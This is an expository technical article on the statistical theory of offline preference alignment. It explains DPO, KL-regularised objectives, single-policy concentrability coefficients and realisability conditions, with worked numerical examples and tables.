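# Single-policy concentrability and realisability in the theory of offline preference alignment

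## Learning from a fixed set of human comparisons

Offline preference alignment trains a language model on a fixed set of human comparisons. Each comparison consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label that records which response a person preferred. The training procedure cannot collect more labels, even when the model begins to write responses that nobody has compared. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses "offline" in this sense, to mean that the model being trained plays no part in collecting the data.

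The theory concerns how good the trained model will be, given the number of comparisons and the responses that appear in them. Its theorems rely mainly on two assumptions. Single-policy concentrability means that the data represent at least one good way of responding, and realisability means that the class of models being searched can express the true quality of responses. Both assumptions belong to the same mathematical framework, which combines an old statistical model of choice with reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how to choose actions for reward.

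### Where the comparisons come from

Preference training usually comes last, after developers have trained a model on a large body of text and fine-tuned it on examples of good answers. The fine-tuned model is the reference policy, written π_ref. A policy is any rule that gives the probability π(y|x) of each response y to each prompt x, so every language model is a policy.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) uses an idealised model of data collection. A prompt x is drawn from a fixed distribution, π_ref generates two responses to it independently, and a label marks one as preferred. Repeating this n times gives the dataset.

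*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes a comparison set with about 33,000 training prompts. Labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, which gave between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. These pairs were strongly correlated, and when the researchers shuffled them together as if they were separate data points, the model overfit in a single pass. The n in a theorem counts independent comparisons, so for a dataset like this it is probably closer to the number of prompts than to the number of pairs. The labels were also noisy, with training labellers agreeing with each other only about 73% of the time.

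The set stays fixed because human feedback is expensive and slow to gather. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, and Ji, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) make it in *Self-Play with Adversarial Critic* about methods that need new annotations at every round.

### A whole response as one action

Most theory treats a language model's complete response as a single action that earns a single reward, after which the episode ends. This is called a contextual bandit, in which the learner sees a context (the prompt), chooses one action (the response) and receives a reward. It is simpler than modelling how the response is written, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, with each token as an action and the text so far as the state.

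The bandit simplification fits the data because each label applies to a whole response. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that even in the token-by-token view, the reward applies to the entire response. The bandit view omits no uncertainty about the environment, because appending a token to a text always gives the same longer text. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) names this absence of unknown dynamics to explore as the main appeal of the bandit formulation.

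Treating a whole response as one action means that the learner gets one number for what may be hundreds of token choices, and it makes the set of actions enormous. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows roughly 10^470 responses of 100 tokens, so an error bound that grows with the number of actions would be useless here. The bound has to depend on the size of the class of models or rewards instead.

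Direct preference optimisation, the method described below, has the same form of loss whether the whole response or each token is treated as an action. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) showed this by rederiving the method with tokens as actions. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its log-probability is the sum of theirs.

### From labels to rewards

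To learn from labels, one needs an assumption about how people produce them. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every response has a true reward r*(x, y), and that the probability of preferring y₁ to y₂ depends only on the difference:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ( r*(x, y₁) − r*(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the sigmoid. Equal rewards give a preference probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The model allows for noisy labels but assumes a consistent ranking of all responses. Tang and colleagues point out that the formulation is imperfect when no such total order exists.

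Given this model, one fits a reward by maximum likelihood. Write y_w for the preferred response in a pair and y_l for the other. Out of a class of candidate reward functions, the method picks the r that makes the recorded labels most probable, by maximising

Σ log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

over the dataset. This is ordinary binary classification, with the difference of two rewards as the score. A candidate that rates y_w above y_l by 2 contributes −0.13 to the sum, while one that rates it below by 2 contributes −2.13, so confident mistakes cost a great deal.

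The formula depends only on the difference between the two responses' rewards. Rewards of 3 and 2 for two responses to a prompt predict the same labels as rewards of 103 and 102, and adding any function of the prompt to the reward leaves the likelihood unchanged. Comparisons therefore identify only reward differences within a prompt, and cannot show that a response to one prompt is better than a response to another. This does no harm when training a policy, since a policy only chooses among responses to a given prompt, but the free constant still has to be fixed by convention. The InstructGPT team shifted its reward model so that the labellers' demonstrations scored zero on average. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) studies rewards that are linear in known features and imposes a constraint on the coefficients.

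### Maximising reward near the reference policy

With a fitted reward r in hand, the obvious step is to train a policy that scores as high as possible on it. Standard practice adds a penalty for moving away from π_ref, and maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the expectation runs over prompts and over responses from π. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(π ‖ π_ref), is the average of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] over the same responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. The constant β > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. The intention is to keep the policy near the responses on which the reward was fitted.

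This objective has an exact solution. Define

π_β(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this definition into the objective and collecting terms turns it into

β · E[ log Z(x) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_β).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π = π_β, so π_β is the unique best policy. Its probabilities are the reference probabilities, each multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with reward.

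Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, one with reference probability 0.9 and reward 0, the other with reference probability 0.1 and reward 1. The better response's probability rises to 23% at β = 1, 45% at β = 0.5, and more than 99.9% at β = 0.1, so small values of β nearly remove the influence of π_ref.

The formula is hard to use directly because Z(x) sums over every possible response. The InstructGPT team instead approached the maximum step by step with a reinforcement learning algorithm, which generated responses during training and scored them with the reward model.

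### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way round both the sum and the reinforcement learning. Taking logarithms in the formula for π_β and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[ π_β(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + β log Z(x).

The last term depends only on the prompt. Since the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences of reward within a prompt, that term cancels as soon as one compares two responses, and the intractable sum goes with it. What remains is a formula for the preference probability in terms of policies alone. One can then fit the policy itself by maximum likelihood, by minimising the average over the dataset of

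−log σ( β log[ π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ] − β log[ π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ] ).

This is the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO). The policy's implicit reward is β times the log-ratio log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]. DPO is the same classification problem as reward fitting, with implicit rewards in place of explicit ones. Each training step raises the probability of y_w relative to y_l, and does so more strongly for pairs that the implicit reward currently ranks incorrectly.

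When β is small, reducing the loss requires large changes to the policy. With β = 0.1, a policy corresponds to a 73% preference for one response over another only if its odds of producing the first rather than the second are e^10, or about 22,000, times those under π_ref.

Tang and colleagues prove a general version of the equivalence. For a family of convex losses that includes DPO's, the policy that globally minimises the loss is also the best KL-regularised policy for some reward that globally minimises the corresponding reward-fitting loss. The argument allows any policy, but a restricted class may contain none whose log-ratios match the true reward.

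In experiments with models of up to six billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO performed at least as well as reinforcement learning. On summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge, DPO beat the reference summaries about 61% of the time, against 57% for the reinforcement learning baseline. For their dialogue task, they used a public set of 170,000 conversations whose responses came from an unknown model, so they approximated π_ref by fine-tuning another model on the preferred responses. The theory's idealised assumption that π_ref generated the data was therefore false, as it is for much work that reuses public datasets.

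### How to read a guarantee

Theorems in this field bound the suboptimality of the learned policy π̂. Let J(π) be the expected true reward of a policy π. Then the suboptimality is J(π*) − J(π̂), where π* is the comparator policy. Ji and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues take the best possible policy as comparator. Huang and colleagues allow any policy at all, which is the more useful choice when the best policy writes responses that never occur in the data. A typical guarantee then reads: with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the dataset,

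J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ constant × √( C · log(|Π|/δ) / n ).

Here n is the number of comparisons, |Π| is the number of policies in the class being searched, and C is a coverage coefficient, which is larger when the data cover the relevant policies less well.

The class size enters through its logarithm because the data have to rule out every bad candidate, and the chance that a given bad candidate fits the labels as well as the truth falls exponentially with n. Doubling the number of candidates therefore requires only a few more comparisons. For infinite classes, theorists use the covering number, which is the number of functions needed to approximate every member to within a small tolerance. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach. For linear functions, the logarithm of the covering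 number is roughly proportional to the number of coefficients, so log|Π| is something like a count of free parameters.

For example, a class of a million policies with δ = 0.05 gives a logarithm of 16.8, since 1,000,000/0.05 is 20 million. With n = 170,000 and both C and the constant set to 1, the bound is √(16.8/170,000), or about 0.01. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the learned policy therefore falls short of the comparator by at most about one hundredth of the scale. The bound shrinks as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times the data.

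Setting the constant to 1 was optimistic. In the bounds of Huang and colleagues it contains the factor e^(2R), where R is the largest possible reward, and they regard this kind of exponential growth as intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model. Reward gaps of 5 and 6, for example, correspond to preference probabilities of 99.3% and 99.8%, which take very many labels to tell apart. With R = 5 the factor is about 22,000, which makes the bound in the example too large to guarantee anything. The class size was also optimistic, since the logarithm of the number of possible settings of a network with six billion 16-bit weights is about 67 billion. The theorems are useful for showing how the error changes with n and with coverage, and which methods need which kind of coverage, but not for forecasting the error of an actual model.

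Some theorems give a faster rate of 1/n. With the same inputs, the error is 16.8/170,000, or about 0.0001, a hundred times smaller than at the slow rate. An error of 0.01 requires about 168,000 comparisons at the slow rate and about 1,700 at the fast one. Zhao and colleagues prove such a fast rate, first for data with numerical rewards and then for comparisons. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) extends it to a penalty that swaps π and π_ref in the divergence.

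The fast rate applies to the regularised objective, which includes the penalty, with π_β as the comparator. By the derivation above, the shortfall of a policy π on that objective is exactly β · KL(π ‖ π_β). This divergence is approximately quadratic near its minimum, so an error of order 1/√n in the fitted reward produces a shortfall of only about 1/n. The advantage disappears when policies are compared on reward without the penalty. Coming within ε of an arbitrary π* then requires β to be about as small as ε, because otherwise the penalty introduces too large an error. The bound of Zhao and colleagues contains a factor of 1/β, so the number of comparisons needed is again of order 1/ε².

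All of these are upper bounds on the error of particular methods. Kim and colleagues prove a lower bound that holds for any method whose comparisons all come from the initial policy, in a setting where a finite list of parameters describes each policy. In the worst case, the error in the target policy's parameters shrinks no faster than √(C/n).

### Accurate on the data, wrong elsewhere

When pairs of responses are drawn from π_ref, the average squared error in the reward differences fitted by maximum likelihood shrinks like log|Π|/n. But training is meant to make the policy write different responses from those π_ref tends to write, and the error on those may be larger.

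A reward model can have a small average error and still lead to a bad policy. Suppose a dataset has 170,000 comparisons for a single prompt. Ordinary responses have a true reward of 1, and one bad response, which π_ref writes once in a million times, has a true reward of 0. There is about a 70% chance that the bad response never appears in the data. If it doesn't, the fitted model could give it a reward of 2. This mistake would add less than 0.00001 to the average squared error, and no comparison in the data would correct it. But a policy trained on this reward with β = 0.05, the smallest value that Rafailov and colleagues tried for DPO, would write the bad response more than 99% of the time, because the formula for π_β multiplies the odds of that response by e^20, or about 485 million.

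Zhu and colleagues formalise this worry in a theorem. For linear rewards, the maximum-likelihood fit converges to the truth when error is measured along the directions the data cover. But in some problems, the policy that picks the response with the highest fitted reward remains, on average, at least 0.1 worse than the best policy for every n greater than 1. Practitioners call the symptom overoptimisation: as training proceeds, the true quality of the responses rises and then falls, while their fitted reward keeps rising. New labels would eventually include a comparison between the overrated response and an ordinary one, which would correct the fit. Huang and colleagues observe that with a fixed dataset, either the comparisons hold too little information for any method to avoid the error, or the usual methods make poor use of the information available.

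## Single-policy concentrability: covering one good policy

A coverage coefficient measures how much a policy relies on responses that are rare in the data, where the fitted rewards are least reliable. Single-policy concentrability is the assumption that this coefficient is moderate for the comparator policy, even if it is large for other policies.

### Density ratios

The starting point is the density ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), which equals 5 for a response that π writes five times as often as π_ref does. The simplest coefficient is the largest density ratio over all prompts and responses, and a single response can make it enormous. Huang and colleagues instead average the ratio over the responses that π itself writes:

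C^π = E_π[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ].

C^π is an average of the ratios, so a bound on the largest ratio also bounds C^π. But the largest ratio can be much larger than C^π. Suppose π_ref produces a certain response one time in a million, π produces it one time in a thousand, and the two policies otherwise agree up to rescaling. The largest ratio is 1,000, but C^π is about 2, because only one in a thousand of π's responses has the large ratio.

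For a single prompt, C^π is the sum of π(y)²/π_ref(y) over all responses. It equals 1 when π and π_ref agree and is larger otherwise, so it behaves like a measure of distance. It equals 1 + 2χ², where χ² is the divergence that Huang and colleagues define as half the average of (π/π_ref − 1)² under π_ref. This follows from expanding the square. Under π_ref, the squared ratio averages to C^π and the ratio averages to 1, so χ² = (C^π − 2 + 1)/2.

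For example, suppose π_ref gives a common response with probability 0.90, an uncommon one with probability 0.09 and a rare one with probability 0.01. A policy that splits its probability equally between the common and uncommon responses has C^π = 0.25/0.90 + 0.25/0.09, or about 3.06, and its largest ratio is 0.5/0.09, or about 5.6. A policy that always gives the rare response has a coefficient of 1/0.01 = 100 by either measure.

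The typical guarantee in the previous section requires C · log(|Π|/δ)/ε² comparisons, up to a constant, for an error of ε. The table uses C^π for C and keeps the earlier inputs (a logarithm of 16.8, an error of 0.01 and a constant of 1).

| Comparator | Largest ratio | C^π | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| π_ref itself | 1 | 1 | 168,000 |
| Half common, half uncommon | 5.6 | 3.06 | 514,000 |
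| Always uncommon | 11.1 | 11.1 | 1.9 million |
| Always rare | 100 | 100 | 16.8 million |

If the largest ratio replaced C^π, the half-and-half policy would need about 934,000 comparisons. The constant of 1 is unrealistic, but it does not affect the proportions between the rows.

Strictly, the denominator of the ratio should be the distribution that produced the data. In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) allow the responses to come from models other than π_ref, as happens when developers reuse a public dataset. A policy can then be close to π_ref but poorly covered if the dataset contains few responses like its own.

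### Carrying an error from the data to another policy

The averaged ratio is useful because of a short calculation that theorists call a change of measure. Let e(y) be an error in the reward of response y. For one prompt,

E_π|e| = Σ π|e| = Σ (π/√π_ref) · (√π_ref · |e|) ≤ √(Σ π²/π_ref) · √(Σ π_ref · e²) = √( C^π · E_ref[e²] ).

The inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, which bounds a sum of products by the product of two root sums of squares. The same argument works for many prompts if every sum is weighted by the probability of the prompt. The average error under π is therefore at most the square root of the product of C^π and the mean squared error under the data.

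In the example above, suppose that the fitted reward is correct for the common and uncommon responses and wrong by 0.1 for the rare one. The mean squared error on the data is 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001. For the policy that always gives the rare response, the bound is √(100 × 0.0001) = 0.1, which equals the true error. For the half-and-half policy, the bound is about 0.017, although the true error is zero. The bound is larger because it must also hold when the same mean squared error comes from the responses that this policy gives.

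Preference data need one more step, because comparisons only limit errors in reward differences. Let d(y) be the fitted reward minus the true one, and let e(y) be d(y) minus the average of d over π_ref's responses to the same prompt. When π_ref generates both responses in a pair independently, the mean of e² is exactly half the mean squared error in the pair's reward difference. The change of measure then shows that the fitted reward misjudges the advantage of π over π_ref by at most

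√( C^π · (mean squared error in reward differences) / 2 ).

The mean squared error shrinks like log|Π|/n, so the bound gives the √(C · log|Π|/n) term in the guarantees. Because the error is centred, its average under π_ref is zero. Subtracting this average turns the ratio in the calculation into the ratio minus one, so we can replace C^π by C^π − 1. The bound is then zero when π = π_ref, as it should be, because a policy's advantage over itself is zero under any reward.

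### Coverage relative to a class of rewards

Density ratios allow for any pattern of error, including a mistake on one rare response and nowhere else. If the reward comes from a restricted class, many of those patterns are impossible. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define a coefficient that counts only the errors some reward in the class could make. For a candidate reward r, write D_r(y, y′) for the amount by which r understates the true reward of y minus that of y′. The coefficient is

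C_r = the largest value, over all r in the class, of E[ D_r(y, y′) ] / √( E_data[ D_r(y, y′)² ] ),

or zero if that value is negative. In the numerator, y comes from the comparator and y′ from a fixed baseline policy. In the denominator, both come from the data. A large C_r means that some candidate reward is nearly right about the comparisons in the data but badly understates the comparator's lead over the baseline.

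Subtracting the baseline's reward removes the constant that comparisons leave undetermined. Without the baseline, a candidate that adds 100 to every true reward would be off by 100 on the comparator's reward while the denominator stayed at zero. Zhan and colleagues recommend using the distribution of one of the two responses in each pair as the baseline. If the comparator is the baseline, the numerator is zero for every candidate, so C_r is also zero. Their bound then has no error term, so the learned policy is at least as good as the baseline.

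C_r² replaces C in their guarantee, and it never exceeds the largest density ratio when the baseline is the data distribution. If π_ref generates both responses and is also the baseline, the centred calculation above gives a tighter bound of (C^π − 1)/2. C_r² equals this bound when the reward class contains every possible reward. For the policy that always gives the rare response, the bound is 49.5.

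Now suppose that the reward is an unknown multiple of the number of sources a response cites, and that the common, uncommon and rare responses cite zero, one and two sources respectively. C_r² falls from 49.5 to about 15, because comparisons between the common and uncommon responses now carry information about the rare one. If π_ref never gave the rare response and instead gave the common one with probability 0.91, C_r² would still be only about 22, whereas the density ratio would be infinite. So of the three coverage conditions, a bound on C_r is the weakest and a bound on the largest ratio is the strongest. The lower coefficient is useful only to the extent that the restriction on the reward is accurate. If readers in fact dislike a second citation, comparisons between the common and uncommon responses are misleading about the rare one. Ji and colleagues use another coefficient that depends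 on the function class in their analysis of self-play.

### One policy or all of them

A change of measure controls the error for one policy, but suboptimality depends on two, the comparator and the policy that training selects. The fitted reward might underestimate the comparator's value, or it might overestimate a worse policy's value and lead training to select that policy. Coverage of the comparator limits only the underestimate. Because the selected policy isn't known in advance, a theorem can guard against overestimates by requiring coverage of every policy in the class. This condition, called all-policy concentrability, bounds the maximum of C^π over the class.

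With the three responses above, the all-policy coefficient is 100 if the class contains the policy that always gives the rare response. A theorem that relies on this coefficient requires 16.8 million comparisons even to compete with the half-and-half policy, while 514,000 is enough under single-policy concentrability. If π_ref also writes a bad response once in a million times, and the class contains a policy that always writes it, the all-policy coefficient rises to a million and the requirement to 168 billion comparisons, but the coefficient of the half-and-half policy hardly changes.

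Huang and colleagues report that methods without pessimism typically have guarantees that scale with all-policy concentrability. Pessimistic methods value each policy at the low end of what the data allow, so a high fitted reward does little to raise the value of a poorly covered policy. This can prevent bad policies from being overrated even when the data don't cover them, in which case the data only need to cover the comparator policy. This applies when preferences come from a reward. When they don't, theoretical work often uses unilateral concentrability, which concerns pairs of policies.

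### Competing with the best covered policy

The comparator policy π is used only to state the guarantee. The method of Zhan and colleagues doesn't take it as an input, so the bound holds for every comparator at once. The learned policy's reward is at least J(π) minus an error term that grows with π's concentrability coefficient, and the strongest guarantee comes from the π that maximises this lower bound.

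Suppose that the common, uncommon and rare responses have true rewards of 0.5, 0.9 and 1, and that the error term is √(16.8 · C^π/n), as in the table. With n = 2,000 comparisons, the policy that always gives the rare response has an error term of about 0.92, so it guarantees a reward of only 0.08. The policy that always gives the uncommon response guarantees 0.59, the highest of the table's four policies. The rare-response policy's guarantee overtakes it at about 75,000 comparisons and reaches 0.90 at 170,000.

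The learned policy is therefore guaranteed to perform nearly as well as the best covered policy, where "covered" depends on the amount of data. If π_ref gave the rare response once in a billion times, no realistic dataset would make that policy a useful comparator. The guarantee would remain near 0.9 at best and would not indicate that a better response existed. But π_ref has a coefficient of 1, so the learned policy cannot be much worse than the model it started from, provided that n is large enough for the other factors in the bound.

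No method can remove the dependence on coverage. Zhan and colleagues prove that for some problems in which the largest ratio is at most C, every method has an expected suboptimality of order √((C − 1)/n) once n is large.

### Origins in offline reinforcement learning

The condition comes from research on learning to act from recorded experience with numerical rewards. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) describes two kinds of dataset that earlier theory could handle. Expert data come from a good policy, and a learner can simply imitate them. Uniform data cover every situation and action, including actions that no sensible policy would choose. Most real datasets fall between these extremes.

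Rashidinejad and colleagues define single-policy concentrability as a bound on the ratio of how often a policy visits a state-action pair to how often that pair appears in the data. For the optimal policy, they call this bound C*, which equals 1 for expert data and grows as the data become less like the optimal policy's behaviour. In a contextual bandit, the ratio includes the frequency of the context as well as the action, so the data must also cover the prompts on which the policy will run. Rashidinejad and colleagues note that some online algorithms already relied on this condition, while offline theory commonly took the maximum of the ratio over all policies.

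They also showed that choosing the action with the highest average recorded reward can fail even when the data cover the best action well. For any dataset size from 500 upwards, they construct a problem in which the best action makes up at least 90% of the data, but this method loses nearly 0.3 in expected reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. It fails because a rare action can look best by luck. Suppose that the best action always gives a reward of 0.5, while many others give 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. If one of the others appears once in the data and happens to give 1, it has the highest average.

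Subtracting a penalty that is larger for actions with fewer records removes the problem. With a single context, this pessimistic rule has a suboptimality of order √(C*/N) for N records, ignoring logarithms, and no method can do better in the worst case when C* is at least 2. The same analysis applies when the target is any well-covered action, optimal or not. With S contexts, where S is at least 2, the rate is √(S(C* − 1)/N) + S/N, and Rashidinejad and colleagues prove a matching lower bound. When the data come from the optimal policy, C* = 1 and the slow square-root term disappears. For problems with many steps, *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a lower bound proportional to S · C*/ε² on the number of records.

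These results rely on a separate estimate for every state, which is impossible when the state is an arbitrary text. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-Policy Concentrability* (Wenhao Zhan and others, 2022) addressed larger problems. It is one of several papers that assume weight realisability, meaning that the learner has a class of functions containing the comparator's density ratio. So even when the data covered the comparator, multi-step theory required more than a class containing the right value function.

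### Why multi-step problems can need more

In a multi-step problem, an action earns a reward and also leads to a new state, so its worth depends on what happens later. The function Q* gives the total reward from taking an action and behaving optimally afterwards. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) prove in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* that a small class containing Q*, together with data covering the optimal policy, is not enough to find a good policy. This holds even under Bellman completeness, the further assumption that looking one step ahead from any candidate value function gives another function available to the learner.

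In this construction, a learner first chooses between two actions. The better one gives slightly more reward on average, by Δ, and leads to a random state in a large group B. The other leads to a random state in a large group A. Each group then leads to its own final state, where the data contain only one of three actions. That safe action gives a reward of 1 after group B and 0 after group A. After group A, one of the two untried actions gives a reward of 1 and the other gives −2, but the learner cannot tell which from the data.

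The learner should therefore try to reach group B and take the safe action. Knowing Q* for the intermediate states does not help it get there, because the optimal value is 1 in both groups. It can either detect the difference in the first reward, which takes about 1/Δ² records, or find an intermediate state that appears both as the result of a first action and as the start of a later step. Because the records are separate single steps, finding such a state takes about as many records as the square root of the number of states. Until one of these methods succeeds, the learner loses about half a unit of reward, even though the coverage coefficient is at most 2 throughout and the class has only four functions.

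Liu and colleagues prove a similar lower bound even when the data records whole trajectories (the full sequence of states and actions). Trajectories do help with the easier task of estimating the value of a given policy. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (2025) proves this under concentrability when the value functions of policies are linear in known features.

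This difficulty does not arise when a whole response is one action, because no later state affects the action's value. The construction also does not carry over directly to token-by-token generation, where the learner knows exactly what text follows from each choice. Liu and colleagues identify conditions that make learning possible, such as a clear gap between the best action and the next best, or a penalty that keeps the policy near a reference. With such a penalty and either Bellman completeness or weight realisability, they recover an error of order √(C/n) on the penalised objective.

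Human labels usually apply to a whole trajectory, so coverage can mean either that the data contain each step often enough or that they contain whole trajectories like the comparator's. Trajectory coverage is much more demanding, because its ratio is the product of the step ratios and can grow exponentially with length. Zhan and colleagues constructed problems in which step coverage is good but every method that learns from trajectory comparisons has a constant error, however much data it gets. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes this to mean that learning from preferences is strictly harder than learning from step-by-step rewards.

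Ren and Xie (2026) give a more positive result in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* They study trajectories of H steps whose true reward is the sum of the step rewards. Under step coverage and a completeness assumption, about H⁴C/ε² trajectories with numerical labels are enough, and comparisons give the same leading dependence on H and C, apart from constants of the preference model. The result probably differs from that of Zhan and colleagues because Ren and Xie draw both trajectories from one policy that chooses each action based on the current state, while Zhan and colleagues allow the two trajectories to come from different distributions and measure coverage against only one of them.

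The sum matters too. Suppose a trajectory succeeds only when every step succeeds, as in a proof, where one wrong line makes the whole invalid. Ren and Xie show that any method may then need on the order of 2^H trajectories, even though the step coefficient is at most 2 and each action has a known, certain effect. A policy that chooses at random between two actions at each step completes a 20-step task about once in a million attempts, so almost all the labels it collects are failures. The trajectory coefficient of the successful policy is also 2^20, or about a million, so it reflects this difficulty, while the step coefficient does not.

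## Realisability: rewards written as policy log-ratios

Good coverage is of little use if every candidate in the class is wrong. Realisability rules this out, and in preference alignment it takes three forms:

- Reward realisability: the class of candidate rewards contains the true reward r*, up to a term that depends only on the prompt.
- Policy realisability: the policy class Π contains π_β, the best of all distributions on the KL-regularised objective with reward r*.
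- Log-ratio realisability: some policy π in Π satisfies r*(x, y) = β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + c(x) for every prompt and response, where c(x) is any function of the prompt.

Methods that fit an explicit reward need the first form. DPO needs the third form because it can express only its implicit rewards.

The second and third forms are equivalent when π_ref gives every response a positive probability. Solving the third for π gives π_ref(y|x) · exp(r*(x, y)/β) times a factor that depends only on the prompt. Since probabilities sum to one, that factor must be 1/Z(x), so π is π_β. The derivation of DPO proves the converse. If π_ref gives some response zero probability, so does π_β, which may still belong to Π. But the log-ratio for that response is then undefined, so no policy can express its reward.

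Some papers use "optimal policy" to mean the best policy in the class. A finite class always has one, so assuming it exists is not a realisability assumption.

The third form also depends on β, because a smaller β requires larger log-ratios to express the same reward gap. A class whose log-ratios all lie between −3 and 3 can express a gap of 1 at β = 1 but not at β = 0.1. Other methods change the condition. The chi-squared method of Huang and colleagues uses a modified identity, and the self-play method of Ji and colleagues requires realisability at every round.

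### When the identity costs nothing

Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO for a policy class that contains every distribution over responses. If π_ref has full support, log-ratio realisability then holds for every reward with a finite Z(x), because π_β is a distribution over responses and therefore in the class.

In the earlier example, the two responses have reference probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 and rewards 0 and 1, and β = 1. The optimal policy gives them probabilities of about 0.77 and 0.23. Their log-ratios are about −0.16 and 0.84, which are the true rewards minus log Z ≈ 0.16. Any other pair of rewards would also equal the optimal policy's log-ratios plus log Z.

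A neural network cannot represent every distribution. In *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) start by comparing dimensions. A reward function on m prompt–response pairs is a list of m numbers, but the implicit rewards of a network with d parameters form a surface of at most d dimensions. Each prompt has about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens, while even a trillion-parameter network has only 10^12 parameters. Almost every possible reward function therefore lies off the surface, even if a different constant can be added to the rewards for each prompt.

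This count is less of a problem than it seems, because human preferences are not a random point in that space. Networks also cannot express most functions of text, yet they predict text well. The important quantity is the distance between the true reward and the surface, which counting dimensions cannot determine.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, expect the gap to be small for heavily overparameterised networks. But they measure it only on the pairs in the dataset. A network with billions of parameters can probably match any target on tens of thousands of pairs, so a match there is little evidence about its log-ratios on the other responses that the trained policy will generate.

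### DPO as a weighted projection

When the true reward is not among the implicit rewards, DPO settles for an approximation that depends on which pairs the dataset compares. Suppose that the dataset compares y with y′ a total of n(y, y′) times, and that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model. Write p* for the true probability that y wins, and p_π for the probability implied by π's implicit reward. The expected loss for one comparison is

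−p* log p_π − (1 − p*) log(1 − p_π),

which equals the entropy of the label plus KL(p* ‖ p_π). The entropy doesn't depend on π, so minimising the expected loss means minimising

Σ n(y, y′) · KL( p*(y, y′) ‖ p_π(y, y′) ).

Gopalan and colleagues describe this as a projection of the true reward onto the set of implicit rewards. If the true reward is in the set, a single policy makes every term zero, so the weights don't matter. Otherwise, the fit is most accurate on the pairs that appear most often in the dataset.

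Their main example has one prompt and three responses, with rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The reference policy is uniform, and the policies in the class have probabilities proportional to (e^θ, e^−θ, 1), with a single parameter θ. The implicit rewards are therefore β · (θ, −θ, 0), up to a constant. Relative to the third response, raising the first also lowers the second, which has the highest reward.

If β = 10 and nearly all comparisons are between the first and third responses, whose true rewards differ by 1, DPO fits βθ = 1, which gives θ = 0.1. The best response's probability falls from 33% to 30%, the second-best response becomes the most likely, and the expected reward falls from 2.00 to 1.97. If the three pairs are compared equally often, θ is about −0.04 and the expected reward rises slightly. The table compares these results with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which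 fits a reward and then maximises it with the KL penalty. The RLHF row assumes the fitted reward is exact.

| Method and most frequent pair | θ | Expected reward | Reward minus KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training (π_ref) | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| DPO, first and third | 0.10 | 1.97 | 1.94 |
| DPO, first and second | −0.05 | 2.02 | 2.01 |
| DPO, second and third | −0.20 | 2.07 | 1.94 |
| DPO, all pairs equally | −0.04 | 2.01 | 2.01 |
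| RLHF | −0.05 | 2.02 | 2.01 |

When comparisons of the second and third responses dominate, the policy earns the highest reward in the table but moves so far from π_ref that it scores below π_ref on the regularised objective. All the gains and losses are small because β = 10 keeps every policy near π_ref. Gopalan and colleagues prove their results for large β, where a linear approximation to the implicit rewards is accurate.

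The failure occurs even though the calculation allows unlimited labels for each pair and uses the exact minimum of the loss. Coverage is also full, because the reference policy gives each response a probability of one third. No policy therefore has a density ratio above 3, and even all-policy concentrability holds. Gopalan and colleagues conclude that full coverage doesn't guarantee that DPO finds the optimal policy.

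However, DPO moves θ in the wrong direction only if the dataset compares the first and third responses more than about 3.6 times as often as each of the other two pairs. Independent draws from a uniform π_ref would produce all three pairs equally often.

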